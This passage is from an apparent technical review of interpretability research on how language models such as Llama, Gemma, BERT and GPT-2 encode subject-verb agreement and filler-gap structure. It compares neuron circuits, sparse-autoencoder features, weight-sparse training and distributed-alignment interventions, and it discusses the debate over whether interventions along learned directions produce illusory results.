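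To see how the features work together, they examined smaller circuits for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have". Some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause, and the model uses them to carry the number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that track the number of a phrase's head noun and stay active until the phrase ends, much like the LSTM's number cells. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) show a feature of this kind in *circuit-tracer*, using the example "The keys on the cabinet". The feature appears to be active at the ends of plural subjects.

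The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases overlapped substantially, which suggests that the models handle both in much the same way. However, Marks and colleagues deliberately kept the circuits they examined by hand small, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the description of how the features interact covers about a fifth of the models' preference for the correct verb.

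### Before and after the projection

Marks and colleagues treated each coordinate of the vectors they studied as a neuron. For MLPs, they used the block's output, after the projection back to the width of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that this choice made neurons look far less sparse than they are.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each hidden MLP neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector to all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP's output. If a single hidden neuron carried grammatical number and influenced the verb equally through every coordinate, a circuit of MLP activations would need one node to capture the whole effect, while a circuit of MLP outputs would need 2,048 nodes to capture half of it. The same information can therefore be localised in the hidden neurons but distributed across the output coordinates.

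Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same four kinds of sentence. For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to select nodes and 40 other pairs to score the circuit. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. They got similar results with Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and when they selected nodes without using matched sentences.

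### How RelP estimates effects

Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP). They developed the method at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *RelP*. Like the simple estimate, RelP multiplies the change in a node's value by a coefficient, but it calculates the coefficient from a simplified version of the model.

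Once the model has processed the sentence, the simplified model treats the attention weights, the factor that normalises the residual stream, and the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input as constants. The calculation is then linear except in the MLPs, where each activation in Llama is the product of two quantities. If these are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second, a total of 12. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to the activation. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. They used the simplified model only to rank the nodes, and scored the circuits on the original model.

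Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with real swaps in GPT-2 Large, on sentences in which the model must predict who receives an object. RelP's estimates for the outputs of MLP blocks had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for the simple gradient estimate.

With RelP, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 MLP neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on agreement, making their circuits about as small as those built from SAE features. RelP's better estimates alone probably do not explain this. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to Pythia-70M but kept the types of neuron that Marks and colleagues had used, they still needed about 1,500 neurons for half of the effect.

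### What the 200 neurons do

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons (32 layers of 14,336), so 200 neurons would be about 0.04% of the total. The fraction of nodes is even smaller, because each neuron counts as a separate node at each token. "The secretaries near the cars" is six tokens, including the start marker, which gives about 2.75 million nodes. The circuit may also contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons, since the same neuron can appear at several tokens.

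The code is thus sparse, though not localised in one or two neurons like the LSTM's long-range code. The low completeness score also rules out the possibility that thousands of other MLP neurons could take over from these 200, because averaging out the 200 would then have done little harm. This is consistent with the probing results, because many more neurons can encode number than the model uses to choose the verb.

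Arora and colleagues also examined a larger circuit of 500 nodes for sentences with a prepositional phrase. At the subject and the preposition, it mostly contains neurons from the middle layers that respond to the noun's number. At the last word before the verb, it contains neurons from the final layers that respond to the verb's number. The table describes four of these neurons.

| Neuron | Where it matters in "The secretaries near the cars" | What it responds to in other text |
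|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, no. 4140 | "secretaries", "near" | Positive at plural nouns in several languages |
| Layer 19, no. 12056 | "secretaries", "near", "cars" | Negative at plural subjects in English, positive at some Spanish and Portuguese verbs |
| Layer 29, no. 10537 | "cars" | Positive or negative before forms of "be" in several languages |
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | "cars" | Positive at English "it", negative at various Russian nouns and pronouns |

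These neurons have an understandable connection to agreement, but most are not pure number detectors. Automatically generated descriptions can miss the connection. Those for the layer 19 neuron mention the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and "direct references to objects or concepts", but not plural subjects.

### What the small circuits leave out

The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism for agreement. All the nodes in this test are MLP activations, so the attention blocks keep running no matter which neurons the researchers average out. Faithfulness here measures how much of the MLPs' contribution the circuit preserves. Agreement also depends on attention heads, which are not among the 200 nodes, to carry number from "secretaries" to the end of the phrase.

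The method also favours neurons that carry number over neurons that help to find the subject. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the subject's number, so a neuron that signals the start of a prepositional phrase has nearly the same value in both. Its estimated effect is therefore close to zero, however much the model depends on it. Replacing its value with the average will also do little harm, because every test sentence has a prepositional phrase in the same place and the average is close to the neuron's normal value. The circuit can therefore get a perfect score without this neuron. RelP adds to the bias by holding attention weights constant, which leaves out any effect a neuron has on where the model attends.

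Two variations of the experiment reduce this problem. Arora and colleagues also selected nodes by comparing each neuron's value with zero, and in one test they set the excluded nodes to zero instead of to their averages. MLP activations again gave the smallest circuits. But the figure of about 200 neurons comes from the paired sentences, so it is best read as a count of the MLP neurons that carry grammatical number through a fixed sentence structure.

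The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the largest effects, Arora and colleagues ranked up to 500,000 connections per sentence and needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. They acknowledge that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They propose grouping similar neurons and improving the automatic descriptions.

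### Neurons or features?

If neurons and SAE features give equally small circuits, neurons have the advantage of belonging to the model itself. With SAEs, part of the effect may be in the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The dictionary also influences the result. A larger dictionary may split a feature for plural nouns into narrower ones, such as plural animals and plural jobs, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one covers the case. Both problems make it harder to say how many features a model uses to represent grammatical number. These concerns may matter less for agreement, though, because dictionary size had little effect on circuit size in Arora and colleagues' tests on Gemma.

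Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) followed up on these results in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by comparing neurons with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the whole MLP. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features were near-copies of single MLP neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies usually accounted for about half or more of all feature activations.

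They were also the features that recurred most reliably after retraining. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons, at least in dictionaries of up to 256,000 features. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 that recurred in a second one, close to the 20,480 you get by counting each neuron in that layer twice, once for positive and once for negative activations. Individual MLP neurons therefore seem to be better units of analysis than is usually assumed.

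But neurons were much worse than transcoder features at detecting rare, specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a neuron and a transcoder feature that detected each of 1,500 word pairs. The selected feature was most active on the right pair in 75.6% of cases, and the selected neuron in almost none. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when they were most active, but harder at weaker activations, where they mixed several meanings. This fits the prediction from superposition that rarer features share neurons, so agreement, which depends on a common feature, may be an unusually favourable case for neurons. Repeating the comparison on rare constructions would show whether small neuron circuits are typical of syntax.

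### Training a model to have small circuits

The models discussed so far were trained without any pressure to keep their circuits small. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) added this pressure by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many coordinates.

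Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers. To find a circuit, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while the model still solved the task, and set the other nodes to their average values. At the same task accuracy, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The number of neurons involved in a behaviour therefore depends on both the behaviour and how the model was trained.

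One of the tasks resembles agreement, because the quotation mark that closes a string must match the one that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active at either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. Solinsky and Pakhomov propose the same split between finding a subject and carrying its number.

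Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. The complete sparse model made these errors, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Like the LSTM's predicted failure on nested sentences, these errors are good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

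Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of equal ability. On harder tasks, the sparse models' circuits still contained nodes with several roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from neurons to weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

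### Readable circuits that the model does not use

A readable circuit can still misrepresent the model. A replication of the sparse-training method on small models trained on simple English stories again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary one, and that these circuits looked interpretable. It then tested the search procedure on a meaningless rule, which was to predict "when" after a sentence opening with a woman's name and "is" after one opening with a man's name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the genuine task of choosing between "he" and "she" had about ten nodes.

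The search can do this because removing nodes changes how the remaining ones behave. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the complete model, but equally to every word in a circuit for "he" and "she". It worked in that circuit only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive everywhere except at the name. Other nodes also responded to different things once the rest of the network was removed.

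Some circuits also failed on sentences that the complete model could handle. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed just as well by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many circuits almost always chose the wrong one.

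These failures are stronger evidence against the search procedure than against sparse training. The replication also set excluded nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Averaging may give more faithful circuits, though Gao and colleagues consider it an imperfect test of faithfulness.

The agreement circuits in Llama are probably less vulnerable, because Arora and colleagues ranked nodes by their estimated effects in the complete model rather than searching for the combination that scored best. But their sentences allow a similar shortcut, because the subject is always the second word in those with a prepositional phrase. A circuit that carries the grammatical number of the second word to the verb would score as well as one that identifies the subject. Testing the same circuit on sentences like "Near the cars, the secretaries" would distinguish the two.

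## Intervening on directions that span many neurons

Each learned feature in Marks and colleagues' circuits is a direction, and moving along it changes many neurons in fixed proportions. Researchers can also edit a model along one direction without searching for a circuit or choosing any neurons. If the edit changes the model's verb from "is" to "are", the choice of verb responds to a pattern across neurons. Such experiments are the main positive evidence that language models encode grammar in a distributed way, although some edits may work through mechanisms that the models do not normally use.

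### How the edit works

A direction d is a list of numbers, one per neuron, whose squares add up to 1. The projection p of the network's activity onto d is the sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by its number in d. To edit a sentence's activity along d, researchers give it the projection of a matched sentence:

edited activity = original activity + (p of the matched sentence − p of the original) × d

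With three neurons, the direction d might be (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). If the singular sentence's projection onto d is −3 and the plural sentence's is 3, the edit adds 6 × d = (4, 4, 2) to the singular sentence's activity.

| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | −3 | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The key to the cabinet, edited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

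The edited activity matches the plural sentence along d, although no neuron has the value it had in that sentence. Activity at right angles to d stays the same. A single-neuron swap is the special case where d is 1 for one neuron and 0 for the rest. To edit a subspace, researchers make the same edit along several directions at right angles to one another.

Neuron 3 has the value 1 in both sentences, so swapping it alone would do nothing. But the edit changes its value to 3, which it has in neither sentence. The main dispute about this method is whether such changes can produce misleading results.

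A direction can lie close to a single neuron's axis, so a successful edit does not by itself show that the code is distributed. The squared entries of d give each neuron's share of the direction, which is 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 in the example. If one neuron out of a thousand had a share of 95%, editing the direction would be almost the same as swapping that neuron.

### Early edits in LSTMs and BERT

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, edited the same English LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues later found the two number cells. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the network's activity. They then paused the network just after the subject and moved its activity slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a logistic probe with weights w, the change is

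0.5 × (correct label − predicted probability) × w

If the subject is plural (label 1) and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.3, the activity moves by 0.35w. The network then reads the rest of the sentence as usual.

On the 41 test sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, a gain of only three sentences. On 369 nonsense versions of these sentences, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of 18 sentences, which is stronger evidence. The edit barely changed how well the network predicted other words. It also made grammatical number easier to decode at later words, even from the gates, which the researchers had not edited.

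The researchers supplied the right answer, so the network did not correct its own errors, but the improvement shows that it uses information along the probe's direction. Giulianelli and colleagues did not report how evenly the probe's weights were spread over the cells, so the edit may have worked largely through the two number cells. They also found that probes trained at the subject did poorly at later words, while probes trained at one word between the subject and the verb worked fairly well at the others. A direction that encodes number at one word may therefore not encode it at the next.

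Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) later edited BERT's information about whether a word belongs to a relative clause, and BERT's choice of verb form changed accordingly. This extended the method from the number of a noun to the structure of the sentence. Hao and Linzen (2023) found that BERT encodes the subject's number linearly, along directions, and that editing this encoding predictably changes the verb form BERT chooses.

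### A number direction shared by English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found the source of a direction encoding grammatical number and some of the neurons that respond to it. They studied Gemma 2B, an 18-layer transformer, on pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager". When they swapped the output of each attention head at the last word, one head in layer 13 had the largest effect on the verb. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to this head's outputs. The first direction clearly separated singular from plural subjects.

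The MLP in the same layer reads the residual stream after the head has written to it. Most of this MLP's contribution to the choice of verb came from one of its roughly 16,000 neurons, number 2069. An MLP activation in Gemma is the product of two values computed from the residual stream, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Neuron 2069 raises the scores of "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and those of "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. The head's output raises this activation after plural subjects and lowers it after singular ones. A few neurons in later MLPs respond to the head in a similar way.

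The same head and neuron were important for Spanish sentences such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante era" ("The engineer who helped the singer was"). Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction from 50 English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. This changed the preferred verb from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Most of the other likely next words stayed the same. In one example, "de", "se" and "en" remained among the top predictions, while the plurals "son" and "eran" replaced the singulars "era", "es" and "fue".

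Unlike the edit in the three-neuron example, this one adds a vector of a chosen length instead of copying a projection from another sentence. The added vector was as long as the head's entire output, which may be more than grammatical number normally contributes. Still, the edit is not the only evidence for the direction's role, because the head's ordinary outputs vary along it and the neurons that favour singular or plural verbs respond to it. The study did not ablate neuron 2069, so it does not show that agreement depends on that neuron. It also covers only one model and two related languages.

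### Distributed in storage, localised at both ends

In Gemma, grammatical number is localised in some parts of the model and distributed in others. The head adds a vector to the residual stream, which has 2,048 coordinates. If the vector were spread evenly across them, each coordinate would get only about 2% of the vector's length. A neuron in the next MLP can still recover the whole signal, because it computes a weighted sum of all the coordinates.

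Suppose that a head writes (2, 2, 1) after a plural subject and (−2, −2, −1) after a singular one, and that a neuron's input weights are the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The neuron receives 3 for plural and −3 for singular. Setting the first coordinate to zero reduces these values to 5/3 and −5/3, so the neuron's input still distinguishes plural from singular. Setting the head's output to zero removes the signal. A researcher who ablated residual coordinates one at a time would conclude that no single one is necessary, while a researcher who ablated heads and MLP activations would find one head that writes the signal and one neuron that reads it.

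The signal is spread over many coordinates of the residual stream only because of the choice of axes, and a rotation could put it all in one coordinate. It also seems to be spread over several words before the head reads it. By the middle layers, "that" and "embarrassed" already carry information about the subject, and the head attends broadly to the context rather than mainly to "executive". A second head, in layer 17, attends to the subject and also favours the correct verb.

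### Learning a direction from its effect

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found their direction in the head's outputs, without using the direction's effect on the verb. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which instead learns a direction by trying edits and keeping those that change the answer.

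Suppose the original sentence is "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". The matched sentence is "I know who the man liked", which can end with a full stop. Researchers choose a layer and a word, start from an arbitrary direction, and replace the original activation's projection onto that direction with the projection from the matched sentence. Training adjusts the direction to make the full stop more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers then test the direction on new sentences.

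The original method learns a rotation of all the coordinates and swaps the first k rotated coordinates. *RAVEL* (2024) saves computation by learning only the k directions it swaps. Studies of syntax have mostly used a single direction. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), for example, represents the whole dependency as one yes-or-no variable for whether a filler such as "who" is present. It looks for this variable at six word positions in each of a small model's 12 layers.

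### One direction for several constructions

Questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked" all contain a filler and a gap. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether Pythia models encode the link between filler and gap in the same way in seven such constructions. They learned directions in the residual stream from six constructions and applied them to the seventh.

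Their score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the edit raises the odds of the matched sentence's continuation. If "him" is four times as likely as the full stop before the edit and half as likely after it, the edit raises the odds of the full stop by a factor of 8, and the score is about 2.1.

The learned directions worked much better on the held-out constructions than on two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other contrasted verbs that need an object with verbs that do not, so it had the same answers, "him" and a full stop, but no filler. The second control matters more because, without it, a direction that only promoted full stops could be mistaken for a general encoding of gaps.

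Transfer varied considerably. A direction learned from sentences about people, with "who", worked less well on sentences about things, with "what", even within one construction, although on most accounts of English grammar this difference should not affect the structure. Directions also transferred better between linguistically similar constructions. Rare constructions tended to benefit from directions learned on common ones, but the evidence for an effect of frequency is weak because there were only seven constructions and the pattern had clear exceptions.

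Directions learned on one-clause sentences also failed in parts of two-clause sentences. They worked before the first verb, where nothing in the text yet shows that a second clause will follow. Their effect dropped at the first verb and recovered only gradually towards the final verb, where the gap is. The encoding that Boguraev and colleagues found is therefore partly shared, but it also depends on the type of filler and the position in the sentence.

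### Shared heads and directions that do not generalise

Different attention heads could write the same vector to the residual stream, so a shared direction does not prove that the model uses the same components. Kumon and Yanaka's swaps provide evidence that it does, because the same few heads were involved in all seven constructions. In Pythia-1B, three heads stood out, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had heads shared across the constructions.

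Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the three heads' activations by factors of up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy on tests with gaps rose or stayed the same, including on types of gap they had not used to find the heads. Accuracy on agreement also rose, but only where a phrase or clause separated subject and verb. Other categories improved noticeably too, including pronoun reference, quantifiers and words like "any". Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general, which would make the mechanism localised but not specific to gaps.

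The heads helped with negative polarity items, which are words like "any", even though the swaps had revealed no mechanism shared by all the constructions that allow these words. For example, the relevant information reached the last word in earlier layers after "no" than in other constructions. A direction that made "any" more likely in one construction would therefore not be good evidence that a model encodes the rule generally.

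Kumon and Yanaka also compared DAS with swapping whole activations. They trained each DAS direction on 200 sentence pairs, then tested both methods on sentences with familiar words and on sentences with entirely new words and a different template. Swapping whole activations gave similar results on both sets. The learned directions did poorly on the new words, which suggests that training had fitted them to particular vocabulary. DAS worked better on single heads, but its scores there also fell on new words.

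This failure shows that the learned direction was not general, but there might be a better one that 200 pairs were too few to find. The failure also weakens the evidence from Boguraev and colleagues, whose tests across "who" and "what" shared some answer words with the training data. Two different methods found something shared across the seven constructions, which is stronger evidence than the learned directions alone.

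### Edits that open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised the more basic objection that an edit may change the answer through neurons that play no part in the model's ordinary computation. They illustrated this with a network that copies its input x. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3. The direction in the last row of the table gives equal weight to neurons 1 and 2 and none to neuron 3.

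| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, edited to match 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Only neuron 3 normally carries the input to the output, and the edit does not change it. Neuron 1 differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. Neuron 2 can affect the output but is 0 for every input, so it is dormant. The edit uses the difference in neuron 1 to change neuron 2. The output then changes exactly as if the input had changed, although the network does not use the edited direction to copy its input.

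MLPs have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP projects 3,072 activations down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell, where 100% means that on average no preference was left.

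| What they swapped | MLP activations in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, the learned direction had a large effect, even though swapping all the activations slightly helped the model. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, in which the disconnected part was the part that three important later heads do not read. Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as genuine. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem seen in the MLP because everything that earlier layers compute at a word has to pass through it.

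The DAS results of Boguraev and colleagues also come from the residual stream, so this objection applies less strongly to them. But each intervention edited the residual stream at only one word. Attention in later layers can still draw on the unedited words, so the edit does not control all the information the model has about the sentence.

### The reply

The developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that the genuine neuron in the toy network fails the same test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), whose two nonzero components have cancelling effects on the output. Wu and colleagues calculate that editing along the first part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

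That calculation leaves the shortened direction at less than unit length. With its length restored to 1, the edit gives the full 5. But the same treatment also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because its connected part points the same way. In this network, therefore, both directions pass the test or both fail it. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the three axes can give the illusory direction the role of neuron 3. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

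Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that requiring a changed answer is too strict, because several components contribute to the answer, and one that shifts half of the preference matters even if it cannot reverse the answer alone. They also found directions that did change answers to factual questions, and these lost their effect without the disconnected part.

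The disagreement is partly about what such an edit should be used to explain. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence of what the network can compute. But the edit would still be misleading about which neurons a model uses for grammar if ordinary sentences never changed the activity in that way.

### When part of the activity does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing every learned direction with swapping the complete activity at the same place. The swap requires no training and transfers everything that differs between the sentences. In the GPT-2 table, the learned direction had a larger effect than the complete swap in both columns.

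For example, suppose that the output is the sum of two neurons, and that the matched sentence changes only the first, by 1. The complete swap then changes the output by 1. An edit along the direction (0.92, 0.38) changes the first neuron by 0.85 and the second by 0.35, so the output changes by about 1.2. The extra effect comes from changing the second neuron, which has the same value in both sentences. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour such directions.

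They tested 90 tasks in 14 models, including agreement tasks and Kumon and Yanaka's constructions. In the final layer, copying all the activity at the last word has exactly the same effect on the prediction as changing the whole sentence. DAS had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. On agreement pairs that differed only in the subject's number, its typical effect was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of changing the sentence, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the sentence, its effect was typically within about 3% of that target.

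They also compared the two methods at 18,221 places in six smaller models, each place being a combination of task, layer and sentence region. DAS had a significantly larger effect than the complete swap at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output but the complete swap had no detectable positive effect, even in combination with another region. Most of these DAS effects were small, but a map of DAS scores would still mark such places as carrying grammatical information.

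Much of the excess came from changes in where later heads attended. Using the difference between the average activities for the two kinds of sentence as the direction produced effects close to those of the complete swap. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found their number direction without training on the model's answers, so this bias does not affect how they found it. Boguraev and colleagues did train their directions on the model's answers, so their scores are better evidence of which constructions share an encoding than of where in the sentence, or how strongly, the model uses it.

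## Testing whether a set of neurons explains the behaviour

Editing a single neuron or a learned direction can change which verb form a model produces without showing how the unedited model chooses it. If a few neurons explain subject-verb agreement, silencing them should disrupt it, a description of what they respond to should hold on new text, and a rival explanation should do worse. Neuron-level explanations have often failed these tests.

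### Knowledge neurons for grammar

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that transformers store a fact, such as the capital of Canada, in two to five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). In one test, BERT fills in the determiner in sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. The researchers used integrated gradients to estimate how much each MLP activation raised the probability of the right word, then looked for neurons with high scores in most sentences.

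Two of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons stood out. One, in the tenth layer, met the criterion for every noun paired with "these" or "those". The other, in the eleventh layer, met it for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". Neither met it for nouns of the opposite number.

The method favours small sets because the researchers adjusted the threshold until between two and five neurons remained. Before this adjustment, an average of 1.9 to 2.6 neurons per noun qualified in the four tests where BERT predicted the determiner. In the four tests where it predicted the noun, the average was 3.9 to 9.8, and the lists for singular or plural nouns as a whole often had more than 20 neurons. The determiner tests may have produced fewer neurons partly because they have only four possible answers.

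The method found the same five neurons for singular verbs and the same ten for plural verbs in four tests of subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, two of which included attractors. Thirteen of these 15 neurons are in the last two layers, so they probably promote verb forms after other components have identified the subject.

Setting BERT's plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of all the plural modifiers tested, including "two" and "several", which the researchers had not used to find the neuron. It raised the probability of most singular modifiers and had little effect on most neutral ones. Setting the singular neuron to zero had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. But these shifts seldom changed BERT's choice. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% in the main test and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points in three variants.

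A neuron can contribute a lot to the model's preference for one word over another without determining which word it prefers. Suppose the logit of "those" exceeds that of "that" by 4, which makes "those" about 55 times as likely. If the plural neuron contributes 1 of the 4, silencing it reduces the ratio by almost two thirds, to about 20, but the model still prefers "those". Other neurons still encode the noun's number, and silencing the plural neuron adds no evidence that the noun is singular. A fairer test of whether these neurons control the choice would also activate the singular neuron.

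Niu and colleagues give two reasons for not calling such neurons knowledge. The first is that the final decision depends on the rest of the model. The second is that the neurons seem to reflect which words occur together rather than a grammatical rule, since silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. The second reason is weaker, because "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so a neuron that encoded only the noun's number would still help to predict it.

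### Control without the rule

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits the weights of an MLP so that a chosen subject leads to a chosen word. On three kinds of fact, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer at least 96% of the time. But after an edit that made the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

They then edited the model to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it kept using plural verbs after "The pilots near the taxi drivers". This is expected, because ROME is meant to leave other subjects unaffected. The result shows that researchers can control the verb after a particular subject almost at will while leaving the general mechanism for agreement intact.

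### A neuron that changes its meaning

Many explanations of neurons are short descriptions, such as "responds to plural nouns", traditionally written by looking for a pattern in the sentences that activate the neuron most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that this pattern can depend on which collection of text the sentences come from. They studied the 768 coordinates of BERT's last-layer output at a marker that opens each text. Among Quora questions, coordinate 221 was highest for those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it was highest for sentences that began with a date, and in novels, for sentences about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

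Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions through the same 768 coordinates, and 14% of randomly chosen sets. A convincing pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a natural unit, at least for coordinates of a layer's output. The same comparison for MLP activations would be more informative.

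Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections. Experiments on agreement often use a few sentence templates, which cover an even narrower range of text. A neuron that tracks the subject's number in "The keys to the cabinet" could respond to something else in a novel.

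### Scoring a description

Top-activating sentences also cannot show whether a description is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that rating only these sentences measures recall, the share of the neuron's activations that fit the description. It does not measure precision, the share of cases fitting the description in which the neuron is active. Suppose a text has 100 nouns, of which 30 are plural and 15 are plural subjects, and a neuron is active at exactly those 15. The descriptions "noun", "plural noun" and "plural subject" all have 100% recall, but their precision is 15%, 50% and 100% respectively. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall.

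| Description | Nouns it covers | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 100 | 100% | 15% | 26% |
| Plural nouns | 30 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Plural subjects | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plural subjects that name people | 5 | 33% | 100% | 50% |

Someone who sees only the top sentences could accept any of the first three descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They made correct descriptions much too narrow or much too broad and checked whether each score fell. Only five methods passed, including F1 and the ordinary correlation between description and activation.

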